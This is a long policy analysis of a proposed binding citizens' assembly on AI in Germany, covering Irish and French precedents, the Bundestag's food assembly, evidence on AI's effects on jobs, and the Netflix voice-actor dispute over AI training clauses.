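The Irish case is good evidence that people drawn from the general public can work through a bitterly divisive subject. The members' views were also fairly close to the electorate's, and their recommendations went further than many politicians had expected. The parties may have found it easier to support a referendum once ordinary citizens had recommended change.

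Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion was advisory, so it does not support the case for a binding one. Parliament could ignore any of its recommendations and rejected the one on non-fatal foetal abnormalities, although four in five assembly members had backed it. Voters made the binding decision in a referendum, which Ireland would have needed even without an assembly because its constitution can change only that way. The abortion question was also much easier to put on a ballot paper than "the use of AI" would be.

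Irish politicians seem to like the advisory model. In June 2026 James Geoghegan, a member of parliament for the governing party Fine Gael, called on the government to set up an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### France

The French climate convention is more useful to supporters of binding force, because President Emmanuel Macron promised at the outset that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He set it up after the yellow vest protests, which had started over a fuel tax. The organisers drew 150 people by lot and asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice.

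The convention met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 and rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. But ministers then rewrote many of the accepted proposals before parliament saw them, and in December Macron said that a text did not become the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it.

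Much of what France enacted was weaker than what the citizens had asked for. They wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. They wanted a tax on new cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms, and the government started it at 1,800. They wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a crime, but parliament created a lesser offence. A referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. The law did make a substantial change by restricting the letting of badly insulated homes, though the convention had wanted compulsory renovation. The members met again in February 2021 and rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

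The two sides still disagree about how many proposals France adopted, because the count depends on whether weakened versions are included. Either way, the case shows that a president's promise gives an assembly little assurance if nobody can enforce it. It also shows that an assembly's proposals can be weakened without anyone openly rejecting them, which supports the campaigns' claim that citizens need some legal protection for their results.

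That protection could stop short of binding force, though. Macron had promised to pass the proposals on, so parliament could have voted them down even if he had kept his word. A rule that parliament must vote on the citizens' original text would have solved the problem of ministers rewriting the proposals. Some proposals were also beyond the power of any French law, such as renegotiating the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which France could not do alone. An assembly on AI would run into the same problem with EU rules.

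### Power without elections

A binding assembly would exercise public power, but voters could never remove its members. People can vote out a government that passes a bad AI law, whereas an assembly of 160 citizens that made the same decision would already have disbanded. The politicians who carried out the decision could truthfully say that they had no choice.

*Referendums aren't always a good idea* (2026), an opinion piece in The Irish Times, makes a similar complaint about referendums. It argues that when a government holds one without having to, it declines to use the judgment voters elected it for, and it asks whether anyone has ever tried to vote out "the people". The complaint applies even more strongly to an assembly, because every voter has a say in a referendum, while almost everyone affected by an assembly's decision would have had only a tiny chance of being selected to take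 part.

Supporters reply that elections provide less control than this suggests. The Humanistische Union considers voters' control over the Bundestag minimal. A German voter has two votes every four years and must use them to judge parties on pensions, defence, migration and every other issue, so no party is likely to lose office over its AI policy. This is a fair point about elections, but it does not make an assembly any more accountable, and even a weak electoral sanction gives politicians some reason to be careful.

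Supporters rely more heavily on other ways to limit power. An assembly deals with one topic and then dissolves, so its members cannot build up lasting power, and they have to live under the rules they make. Organisers can publish the evidence and the reasons for each decision, and courts could still strike down anything that violated basic rights. These safeguards work well against corruption and entrenchment but less well against honest mistakes, which are a serious possibility with a technology that changes month by month. If a rule turned out badly two years later, someone would need the power to repeal it. Giving parliament that power from the start would make the assembly's decision hardly binding, but otherwise the country would have to wait for another assembly.

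A referendum offers a stronger reply, because the whole electorate would approve or reject the assembly's proposal. The Humanistische Union has worked out a German version, partly because it accepts that the Basic Law does not allow an assembly's decisions to bind the state. It proposes a permanent "citizens' chamber" of 160 people drawn by lot. They would work full time for two years and could not serve again. They would be paid about as much as Bundestag members and guaranteed a return to their old jobs. The chamber could set up an assembly on a single topic such as AI. If the assembly recommended a new law, the Bundestag would have to consider it and either adopt it, in whole or in part, or give reasons for refusing. The chamber could then drop the matter or draft its own bill and put it to a binding national vote. The association thinks this would require amendments to the Basic Law but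 no new constitution.

A policy paper by Mehr Demokratie (2025) also has a chapter on combining assemblies with popular votes. The combination lets an assembly take a proposal past a reluctant parliament, while other voters can still reject it. Irish voters used this power in March 2024, when they rejected two constitutional amendments on the family and care by large majorities, although the idea for both had come from a later citizens' assembly. The government had softened the assembly's wording on care, so it is hard to tell how voters would have treated the original.

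However, voters might be a poor check on a long package of technical rules. The French convention recommended a referendum for only a few of its 149 proposals, and an assembly on AI could easily produce as many. It would have to put a few clear questions to voters, such as whether employers may use AI to dismiss people, and leave the rest to parliament.

The referendum also changes what Fairness Jetzt is asking for, because the recommendations would become binding only if most voters approved them. The campaign has not said whether it would accept this condition.

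## The case for parliament and for advisory assemblies

Opponents of a binding assembly disagree about the alternative. Some think that elected members should decide and that even advisory assemblies weaken them. Others want more advisory assemblies because they believe that advice from citizens makes a parliament stronger. In 2025 the two camps argued over a small office in the Bundestag's administration.

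### The closing of the assembly unit

The office was the citizens' assembly unit (*Stabsstelle Bürgerräte*), which organised assemblies for the Bundestag and was three years old. Julia Klöckner, a Christian Democrat (CDU) who became president of the Bundestag in March 2025, dissolved it that summer. Claudine Nierth, the spokeswoman of Mehr Demokratie, complained in *Soziale Ungleichheit* (2025), the autumn issue of the association's magazine, that the unit and its money were gone and that the new president would not talk to the association about assemblies. According to *A terrible signal* (2025), an article on a website that Mehr Demokratie runs, most people learned of the closure only in the last week of November, when the Frankfurter Rundschau and many other media reported it.

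The CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) had, however, promised in their coalition agreement to continue "dialogue-based forms of participation", such as citizens' assemblies of the Bundestag, as a supplement to representative democracy. They specified no topic, number or date, and the promise was purely political, so nobody could enforce it in court.

According to the Humanistische Union, the unit closed because it had nothing to organise after the coalition parties could not agree on a new assembly. The Bundestag could set the unit up again if it commissioned another assembly, but the Humanistische Union thought this unlikely before the next election because the CDU and CSU refused. The SPD's leaders, Lars Klingbeil and Bärbel Bas, wrote to Nierth that they valued her association's work but had not been able to influence the decision directly. They were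 looking for new ways to keep to the agreement. Bas had been president of the Bundestag during the food assembly.

This is discouraging for Fairness Jetzt. The coalition has not delivered the advisory assemblies it promised, and Fairness Jetzt's demand for binding recommendations goes much further.

### Klöckner's objection

Two of Klöckner's critics summarise her reasons differently. According to the Humanistische Union, she wanted to avoid the impression that parliament was losing importance. David Löw-Beer works at the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Potsdam, which studies assemblies. In *Citizens' Assemblies Strengthen Parliaments*, Löw-Beer (2025) reports that she argued that assemblies diminish parliament's power.

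The claim about power is hard to defend if it means formal power, since the Bundestag can ignore an advisory assembly's report.

The worry about the impression assemblies give is more serious. If the Bundestag regularly asks 160 people drawn by lot what citizens want, voters may start to question the role of its own members. Members who reject the recommendations can look as if they are rejecting the public, although nobody elected the 160. Someone who shares Klöckner's view could reasonably call the resulting pressure on members a shift of power, even though no rule has changed.

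There is also a practical case for leaving decisions to parliament. An assembly looks at one subject for a few months, while the Bundestag has to fit each measure into the budget and existing law. For example, when the food assembly made its recommendation on meals in hospitals and care homes, its members assumed that care insurance paid for the food in care homes. The SPD group pointed out that residents pay for it themselves, so stricter standards could raise their bills. The exchange appears in the Bundestag's *Sachstandsbericht des Ausschusses für Ernährung und Landwirtschaft* (2025), the agriculture committee's report on how it dealt with the assembly's proposals.

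Professional moderators, an advisory board and fact-checkers did not prevent that mistake. It did no harm because the recommendation was only advice and a committee checked it. If the recommendation had been binding, the mistake would have been harder to correct. The case is therefore a reason not to make recommendations binding, but hardly a reason not to consult citizens.

### How advice could strengthen a parliament

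Löw-Beer agrees with Klöckner that parliament should decide, and writes that assemblies lack the democratic legitimacy to make binding decisions. But he thinks advisory assemblies give politicians more room to act. RIFS has accompanied numerous assemblies and interviewed citizens, officials and politicians. The politicians repeatedly told its researchers that they had learned things from assemblies that they could not learn from surveys or media coverage, such as which problems mattered in daily life and which solutions a mixed group might support.

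This could help most when a party privately favours a reform but expects voters to punish whoever proposes it. If a cross-section of the public studies the question and supports the reform, proposing it looks less risky. Löw-Beer cites the Irish convention that discussed same-sex marriage. He writes that the Irish parliament had stable majorities for reform, but agreements had failed because politicians expected massive public resistance.

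The German assembly on taxes in 2025 produced a result of this kind. The organisers wrote to 2,000 people, got 100 replies and chose 40 members, partly by political orientation. The AfD, a far-right party, wants to abolish inheritance tax, the CDU would prefer to keep it as it is and the Left wants to raise much more from it. Yet 36 of the 39 people who voted on the subject backed a common reform, which would tax large inherited businesses but exempt the first 13 million euros. Forty people are a small sample, and 95 percent of those invited had not replied. Still, the result might show the parties that inheritance tax is less contentious among voters than among themselves. Mehr Demokratie acknowledged in its magazine that it could not yet see any direct political effect from the assembly.

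The Humanistische Union also defends advisory assemblies, although it thinks they have little power. It asks how fragile a parliament must be to feel threatened by suggestions. To give the advice more weight, it wants parliaments to have a duty to consider the assemblies' recommendations (*Befassungspflicht*), without being obliged to adopt them.

Academic critics are less sure that advice does much good. Dean and colleagues cite arguments that such assemblies are too detached from politics, too weak to challenge those in power or merely a democratic veneer. Löw-Beer's evidence does not fully rebut these arguments, because his post gives no figures and politicians who say they found an assembly useful may still have voted as they would have without it.

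### What the Bundestag did with the food assembly's advice

The food assembly is the only citizens' assembly the Bundestag has set up, so it is the obvious test. The Bundestag took its results more seriously than many councils take the results of their own assemblies. It debated the report in plenary at a prominent time on 14 March 2024 and sent it to five committees.

| Rank | Recommendation | Hearing or discussion in committee |
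|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free lunch for all children | Public hearing, May 2024 |
| 2 | Compulsory state label to make informed shopping easier | Public hearing, November 2024 |
| 3 | Duty on food retailers to pass on edible food | Public hearing, September 2024 |
| 4 | Clear information on animals' origin and living conditions | None of its own |
| 5 | New approach to taxing food | Closed discussion, December 2024 |
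| 6 | Healthy meals in hospitals and care homes | Closed hearing, November 2024 |
| 7 | Levy to pay for animal welfare | None of its own |
| 8 | Age limit for energy drinks | Public hearing, September 2024 |
| 9 | More food inspectors and clearer published results | None of its own |

Two assembly members could speak at each of the four public hearings, alongside academics and interest groups. Trade associations for food, drink or retail companies appeared at every hearing. Consumer groups and food banks also sent people, but without the assembly members, the committee would have heard almost entirely from people with a professional interest in the subject. Supporters of advisory assemblies see this as a good reason to add citizens to the usual process.

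Then the government fell, and the early election of February 2025 ended the committee's work. The committee produced its report shortly before the vote. The chairman praised the citizens' seriousness and wished some of the Bundestag's own meetings had a similar atmosphere. But the committee had found no majority for any decision beyond taking note of the recommendations. In the statement *Bürgerratsempfehlungen auf Agenda der nächsten Wahlperiode setzen*, Mittag and Künast, the SPD and Green spokeswomen on food, called for the proposals to guide policy after the election as well, and their parliamentary groups drafted a joint motion to that end.

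The newly elected Bundestag again referred the citizens' report to its agriculture committee on 9 September 2025. By February 2026, two years after the handover, it had implemented none of the nine recommendations, according to *I googled it first* (2026), an interview with two former assembly members. One of them, Karen Bömelburg, could not understand why nothing was happening, since an age limit for energy drinks would cost nothing and there had been agreement on the duty to pass on edible food, she said. Former members still met online once a month to keep their proposals alive.

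The early election explains part of this, because it cut the process short and removed the majority that had wanted the assembly. It does not explain why the committee could not agree on anything after its four public hearings, or why an inexpensive measure made no visible progress in the following year. There may be good objections to the measure, since it would restrict a legal product. If so, a duty to consider the recommendation would at least have required the Bundestag to state them.

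### What the evaluators found

The Bundestag commissioned the University of Wuppertal and the research company Verian to evaluate the assembly. The evaluators know the field well but are not quite neutral. The university and Mehr Demokratie jointly count assemblies each year, and Hans Lietzmann, a member of the evaluation team, had co-written a guide to setting them up.

Their first report, by Sack, Freier and colleagues (2024), *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Abschlussbericht Teil 1*, dealt with the assembly's own work. They judged the assembly a success by the Bundestag's standard, which was to provide an accurate picture of the measures citizens wanted. Discussions were almost always respectful, and men and women spoke about equally. Members learned about food policy and came to appreciate how hard parliamentary work is. Only two people were very dissatisfied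 with how the organisers ran the assembly.

Many members disliked the voting, however. They felt rushed, found the procedure unclear and objected when topics they had already voted out, such as education, came back. The online evenings were less popular than the weekends in Berlin. The government was writing its own food strategy at the same time and adopted it shortly after the citizens made their recommendations, which made it harder to explain what the assembly was for.

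Sack and colleagues advised the Bundestag to coordinate the next assembly with any laws already in preparation, and to choose a narrower topic on which the federal level clearly has the power to act. Fairness Jetzt's proposed topic, the use of AI, fits that description poorly because it is at least as broad as food and much of the law on it comes from the EU.

Speck and Hennes (2024), in *Die Empfehlungen des Bürgerrats „Ernährung im Wandel“ sind vielversprechend und ambitioniert*, found the assembly's recommendations very concrete and largely in line with current science. Melanie Speck had been on the assembly's advisory board, so their assessment is informed but not independent.

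*Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Abschlussbericht Teil 2* (Sack, Marx and colleagues, 2025), the second evaluation report, followed the recommendations through the Bundestag. The researchers compared political documents from before and after the assembly's vote, analysed press and social media coverage, and surveyed the former members again about a year after the handover. They found the parliamentary process largely transparent and fair, although citizens sometimes ended up on the defensive against professional speakers. Some politicians also used the debates to argue for or against assemblies in general instead of discussing food.

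The assembly had helped shape the food debate in the Bundestag and had attracted a lot of media attention. But the researchers found no measurable change in policy, and the former members were disappointed. The researchers stressed, however, that the early election made a fair judgement difficult.

On this evidence, both sides have claimed too much. Nierth called the assembly "a complete success" and cited the evaluation, but the evaluators found that it had not changed policy. Klöckner's argument about lost power is also overstated, because the Bundestag kept full control throughout and did very little with it. The assembly did change parliament's agenda, and whether that is welcome depends on whether one thinks parliament should set it alone.

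Sack and colleagues recommended that the Bundestag decide how it will handle an assembly's results before inviting anyone, and commission the assembly in the first year of its four-year term. It is too late for that in the current term, but an assembly on AI set up in early 2027 would still have about two years before the next regular election, slightly more time than the food assembly had. They also thought it essential to preserve the administration's experience and advised the Bundestag to make the unit's work permanent. Klöckner closed the unit a few months before their report appeared in October 2025, and the report still listed it as a publisher's contact.

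### How often governments follow the advice

Research on climate assemblies suggests that the food assembly's fate is fairly common. In *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, Pfeffer and Newig examined more than 450 recommendations from climate assemblies in five countries. They concluded that assemblies can lead governments to adopt more ambitious policies, but rarely have.

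Whether an assembly leads to more ambitious policy is a stricter test of its influence than the share of its recommendations a government adopts. A government can accept a proposal it was already planning, which makes the assembly appear influential even though it changed nothing. Adoption rates can also understate an assembly's influence, because the assembly might strengthen a law that never mentions it or persuade a government to drop a bad idea. The stricter test is more useful for finding out whether advice makes a difference, but it requires a judgement about what the government would otherwise have done.

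An assembly's influence seems to depend partly on the level of government. The World Resources Institute's study *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* found that climate assemblies had more influence on local than on national policy. Mehr Demokratie reports that Kirchseeon in Bavaria intends to carry out almost all of its assembly's 73 recommendations. A town council can often act on such proposals itself, but AI policy looks much more like national policy, where a recommendation may need action by two chambers, several ministries, the federal states and sometimes the EU.

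Some national citizens' assemblies have preceded major decisions. The French National Assembly legalised assisted dying on 15 July 2026 after a citizens' assembly on the subject, though timing alone does not show that the assembly caused the law. According to Mehr Demokratie, an Irish assembly on drug use has visibly but only partly influenced the country's new drugs strategy. Ireland, the usual model for supporters, had no active assembly when Swissinfo reported on the subject in 2026.

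Politicians' own interests may explain much of the variation. Pfeffer and Newig argue in *Political embedding of climate assemblies* that designers should first consider how politicians will use an assembly, and should welcome some of that strategic use. A minister who needs public backing for an unpopular measure has a reason to listen to citizens who support it. The food assembly lost most such allies at the 2025 election. The SPD, Greens, liberal FDP and Left had voted to create it, but the CDU/CSU, which leads the present government, had not.

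If advisory assemblies work mainly when someone in power wants them to, they are weakest where citizens disagree with the government. A legal duty to carry out the recommendations would remove this dependence on political support, but politicians would first have to agree to it.

### What the public and the parties want

Most Germans like the idea of assemblies. The evaluation included two surveys of the general public about the food assembly, each of about 2,000 people. In the first, in December 2023, few people had heard of it, but they viewed the idea favourably. In the second, four-fifths thought setting it up had been a good idea, and the same share wanted more assemblies. Almost nine in ten wanted politicians to take the recommendations into account.

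A study for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the SPD, found somewhat lower support. Two-thirds of Germans wanted more ways to participate between elections, and the same share considered citizens' assemblies a sensible proposal, according to an article by Jannis Koltermann in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. In 2026 the Democracy Monitor survey found that most people wanted to keep representative democracy but also to be meaningfully involved between elections.

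These figures offer little support for Klöckner's position, but they don't show support for Fairness Jetzt's demand either. People can want politicians to take advice into account and still want to leave the decision to them, a view closest to the Humanistische Union's duty to consider. The opinions may also be fairly weak, since people can easily approve of something they have barely heard of. It is hard to say how many would still approve after an assembly had recommended something they disliked, such as a tax on meat.

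Politicians disagree most sharply at the federal level. The Greens said after the food hearings that assemblies on other subjects would be useful. In September 2026 the Left called for one on German unity, arguing that inequality between east and west was getting worse (Die Sachsen News, *Linke*, 2026). The party asked the Bundestag to set up an assembly on equal living conditions throughout the country, and the Bundestag scheduled a debate for 8 October (Hausding, *Einberufung eines Bürgerrates zu gleichwertigen Lebensverhältnissen*, 2026).

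The states have been more willing to use assemblies. Brandenburg's parliament voted in June 2026 to set up an assembly on public broadcasting. North Rhine-Westphalia held its first statewide assembly, on public services for all generations. The recommendations included a chatbot for questions about care. In Berlin six parties want to strengthen assemblies or use them more often, while the parties in Saxony-Anhalt disagreed about them before the state election in September.

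The political scientist Norbert Kersting expects assemblies to develop from the bottom up for now. He told Der Spiegel that they need lobbying and that the CDU in particular strongly opposes them. He thinks that if local and state assemblies produce good results, assemblies could return to the federal level as a permanent institution.

The distribution of seats in the Bundestag supports the same conclusion. The FDP, one of the four parties that created the food assembly, lost all its seats in 2025. The other three won 269 of the 630 seats, so even if all their members voted for an assembly on AI, they would need votes from the CDU/CSU or the AfD.

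## What AI is doing to jobs and creative work

The claim from the June rally that AI could soon affect up to 60 percent of all jobs probably goes back to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In the IMF staff discussion note *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and almost 40 percent worldwide are exposed to AI. The report on the rally used nearly the same words as headlines such as The Decoder's *AI could affect up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies*, but omitted that the figure applied to advanced economies. The figure is genuine, but it is almost three years old and does not measure how many jobs will disappear.

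### What the 60 percent measures

The economists used an existing index that compares what AI applications can do with the abilities each occupation requires. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median. They used a second index, which they called complementarity, to estimate how well an occupation's skills and its social, ethical and physical setting shield it from replacement. Judges score high on both. AI is good at analysing texts, but society is unlikely to let it hand down rulings unsupervised, so AI will probably make judges more productive. Office clerks are also highly exposed but have much less protection.

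| Group | Share of jobs in advanced economies | Examples | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | 27% | Surgeons, lawyers, judges | Supports workers who have the skills to use it |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 33% | Clerks, telemarketers | More likely to replace tasks and hold down wages |
| Low exposure | 40% | Dishwashers, performers | Little or none |

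Even the jobs in the second row need not disappear, because employers can respond to the same exposure in different ways. In an invented example, ten clerks at an insurance company handle 1,000 claims a week and spend 40 percent of their time writing letters. An AI system halves the time the letters take, which frees 20 percent of their working hours. Eight clerks could now do the same work, so the company might cut two posts. If faster service attracted customers, it might instead keep all ten clerks and handle 1,250 claims a week. It might also keep all ten on the same 1,000 claims and give difficult cases more time.

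Cazzaniga and colleagues noted that employers may need fewer workers even in the first row if AI makes some of them more productive.

The use of the median also makes the figure less useful for predicting the future. If AI became twice as capable in every occupation, the same occupations would still score above the median, and the result would still be 60 percent. The word "soon" has little support, since the economists wrote that the pace of adoption was difficult to foresee. The 60 percent figure is also not specific to Germany. The share of highly exposed jobs ranged from about 46 to 77 percent across individual advanced economies, and the detailed analysis of workers covered Britain and the US but not Germany.

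Findings on who gains and who loses may be more useful to a citizens' assembly. In the six countries that Cazzaniga and colleagues examined in detail, the jobs most at risk of replacement were spread fairly evenly across income groups, while the jobs AI is likely to support were concentrated among high earners. Graduates were more exposed than other workers but also more likely to benefit. An assembly that mirrored the population would therefore include people with quite different stakes in AI.

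### What has happened to employment so far

Much of the German evidence concerns how far AI has spread and what companies expect from it. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, a report from the Institute for Employment Research in Nuremberg, Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) found that one in four German establishments now uses generative AI, which produces text or images. Large establishments, young ones and those in knowledge-intensive services use it most. Most of these establishments rely on freely available tools, and about half have spent money on the technology. A survey of employers probably misses some staff who use AI without telling anyone. Still, three in four establishments report no use, so a large effect on total employment would be surprising at this stage.

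According to IWH (2026), an economic research institute in Halle, Kropp and colleagues (2026) found that digitalisation and AI make it technically possible for machines to do more of the work in many German occupations, but that job losses do not automatically follow.

Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI drückt die Löhne* that many German companies that already use AI expect it to lower wages over the next five years, above all for people with little experience. The companies may be wrong, but if they are right, AI could hurt many people who keep their jobs, and employment statistics would not show it.

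In 2026 members of the Bundestag asked the government whether a decline in entry-level jobs in Switzerland that had been linked to AI might also be emerging in Germany. They cited an item from June by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, on the first companies to see AI as an alternative to qualifications.

The Swiss business federation economiesuisse disputes that there is a problem. Its article *KI vernichtet Jobs* (2026) cites a study in which companies that made intensive, systematic use of AI hired more staff, including beginners, and concludes that AI creates jobs. That conclusion goes too far, because growing companies may find it easier to invest in AI, and they may take business from competitors that then cut staff.

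The evidence of harm to young workers is stronger in the US. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. This does not necessarily mean that 19 percent of those jobs have gone, because the same gap would appear if employment in them stayed level while employment in the comparison group grew by 23 percent.

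Hiring in France has followed a similar pattern. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in highly exposed occupations in March 2026, according to *KI und der Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a note from a university in Deggendorf, Bavaria. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but the result does not contradict the French one.

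Suppose a company has 100 employees. Ten leave every year, and the company normally replaces them with ten beginners. After introducing AI, it hires only five. A study of hiring would find that hiring of beginners had halved, while a study of headcount would find a fall of 5 percent, which is easy to miss in a weak economy. A study of unemployment might find no change, because the company dismissed nobody and the five people it didn't hire found other work or stayed at university. Companies in Germany and France may be especially likely to adjust this way, because dismissing staff is harder there than in the US.

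The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of other changes since late 2022. The Austrian parliament points out in a paper on AI and skills that the IT industry is cutting jobs after years of heavy hiring and during a general economic slowdown. Programmers' jobs are highly exposed to AI, so simply comparing them with less exposed jobs would attribute all of these cuts to AI. The paper also notes that costs, law, company organisation and culture can delay the replacement of workers even where the technology is ready. Studies that find little effect may therefore have been done too early to detect a larger one.

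The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one made at the rally. AI may already be making it harder for young people to start a career in some occupations, but the studies do not show that it is eliminating a large share of all jobs. The possible effect on young people would still be a reasonable subject for an assembly.

### The voice actors and Netflix

Cazzaniga and colleagues placed performers among the workers least exposed to AI, but a voice actress at the June rally spoke about pressure to let Netflix train AI on her voice. She was describing the Assignment of Rights agreement, a contract that Netflix introduced at the start of 2026. Voice actors sign it with the dubbing studios that produce German versions for Netflix.

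The contract's rules on AI come from a deal that Netflix made in 2025 with the actors' union BFFS (Bundesverband Schauspiel). BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), the text of the deal, distinguishes several uses of a recording:

| Use of the recording | Does the actor have to give separate consent? |
|---|---|
| Removing noise or adjusting timing and pitch | No |
| Editing it digitally while keeping the dialogue essentially the same | No |
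| Editing it digitally to change the dialogue substantially | Yes, unless a particular market requires the change |
| Making an AI copy of the actor's recognisable voice speak a role the actor was not hired for | Yes |
| Using it to create an artificial voice that belongs to no real person, for such a role | Yes |
| Using it to operate, optimise and improve Netflix's AI systems | No, the actor consents by signing the contract, as far as the law requires consent |

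The dispute is mainly about the last row. The clause never mentions training, but lawyers on both sides think training is covered. The VDS (Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen), an association of professional voice actors, urged its members not to sign. It argues that consent is hardly voluntary if people who refuse get no more work from Netflix. The contract also provides no extra pay for training, according to *Netflix unter Druck* (Hesse, 2026).

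Netflix has replied that the actors misunderstood the clause. In February a spokesperson said the company was taking their concerns seriously, according to The Star's *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026). Netflix maintains that it uses AI lawfully and copies a voice only with the actor's separate consent. In Galaxus' *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, BFFS board member Till Völger said Netflix had also promised not to use fully automated dubbing. The article raises but does not answer the question of why the company would then need general consent to free training.

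The BFFS and the VDS both represent voice actors but disagree about whether the contract with Netflix protects them. The BFFS, which has more than 4,300 members to the VDS's fewer than 700, defends the contract. The union argues that the boycott deprives actors of roles and fees and cannot stop AI. Marcus Off, the German voice of Johnny Depp, said that without the union there would be no AI rules with Netflix, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*.

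### The legal arguments

The VDS and the BFFS have each commissioned a legal opinion. Spirit Legal, the law firm working for the VDS, considered central clauses of the Netflix contract invalid and advised actors not to sign it, according to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*. *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal* (Wandtke, 2026), written for the BFFS, rejected most of that reasoning. Artur-Axel Wandtke, a retired professor of copyright law, sits on the union's advisory board. VDS members criticised this, and the union replied that the board had played no part in the negotiations.

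Under German copyright law, a company generally needs a voice actor's permission to use a performance. Spirit Legal argued that Netflix's training clause is too vague to give this permission, so it gives Netflix no rights. Wandtke answered that vagueness does not make such a clause invalid. When a contract is unclear, courts assume that the performer granted only the rights the contract's purpose requires. In his view, actors who sign therefore give away less than they may fear.

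Spirit Legal also feared that the general consent would undermine the separate consent required for copied and artificial voices. The text supports Wandtke on this point, since under it the general clause doesn't affect those requirements. Enforcing them could be harder, because an actor can't hear whose recordings went into an artificial voice. Wandtke pointed out that actors can request information about their data, and that a court could expect Netflix to explain what it had done. He also thought the deal improved on the law, which gives actors no specific right to forbid artificial voices that resemble no one.

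The two opinions differ less on data protection. Wandtke agreed that a voice can be biometric data, which EU law protects especially strictly. But he thought the strict rules applied only to systems that aim to identify a person, whereas dubbing normally aims to portray a character. Spirit Legal objected to all-or-nothing consent and argued that nobody can completely remove a voice from a trained AI system. If that is right, the system will keep what it has learned from actors even after they withdraw their consent.

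The contract grants rights for at least 50 years. German law protects a performance for 50 years after publication, so the contract would in effect cover the whole period in which actors could object on copyright grounds. They can defend their voice itself for life, as part of their personality.

Spirit Legal warned that actors who sign might have to challenge each clause in court at their own expense. Wandtke replied that an invalid clause has no effect from the start and that unions often pay for test cases. Both points can be true, because somebody still has to sue if Netflix insists that an invalid clause is valid. When Spirit Legal published its opinion in February, no court had ruled on AI clauses in dubbing contracts.

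### Where the dispute stands

The dispute over AI clauses has already changed what viewers hear. Netflix replaced the German voices of two central characters in an animated *Stranger Things* series, according to heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. Peters (2026) reported in *Netflix schafft sich ab* that it has since done the same in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*. Several Netflix productions have appeared without German audio. Natascha Geisler was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until she refused to sign an AI clause, according to TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix*. The VDS estimates that two-thirds of voice actors are refusing to sign, but nobody has independently checked this figure.

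In September the VDS complained to the Federal Cartel Office that Netflix might be abusing its market position. It also supported a complaint by several voice actors to Berlin's data protection authority. In mid-November the outcome still depended on these authorities and the courts, according to *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026).

The first important ruling may come from a different case. Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, plans to sue Netflix for allegedly having trained AI on his recordings without his knowledge or consent. Klemm bases the claim on information Netflix gave him about his data, according to medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026). He intended to file the suit by the end of the year with support from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, according to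 the Taiwanese news report *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (林, 2026). The case could help settle whether Netflix needs consent for training. If Netflix doesn't need it, refusing to sign the new clause would protect the actors much less than they hope.

Meanwhile the BFFS has negotiated more money. From January 2027 the annual pool of extra payments for successful productions will rise from 475,000 to 750,000 euros, and Netflix will contribute to pensions for the dubbing it commissions. The cast of the most successful series would share about 71,000 euros. The announcement did not mention training. Schock pointed out that actors who refuse the contract get neither the work nor the extra payments.

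This dispute would suit a citizens' assembly better than the broad topic of "the use of AI". Members could decide whether a company may make consent to AI training a condition of work, and whether it should pay for that consent. They would have to hear from both the VDS and the BFFS, and from viewers who mostly want their series in German.

### What works councils and unions can already do

Even without a citizens' assembly, employees in Germany can get a say over AI at work by electing a works council (*Betriebsrat*) to represent them. They can do this in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. The Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*) obliges employers to inform the council in good time if they plan to use AI in work processes. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays for the expert.

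The council's strongest right is that the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Many AI systems record who used them and for what, so this right covers a lot of workplace software. The council must also agree to guidelines for selecting people for hiring, transfer or dismissal, including those an AI system helped to draw up.

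These rights have limits. In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, partly because the employer could not see the data. If AI leads to large job cuts in a company with more than 20 employees, the works council can usually secure compensation for those affected but cannot forbid the cuts.

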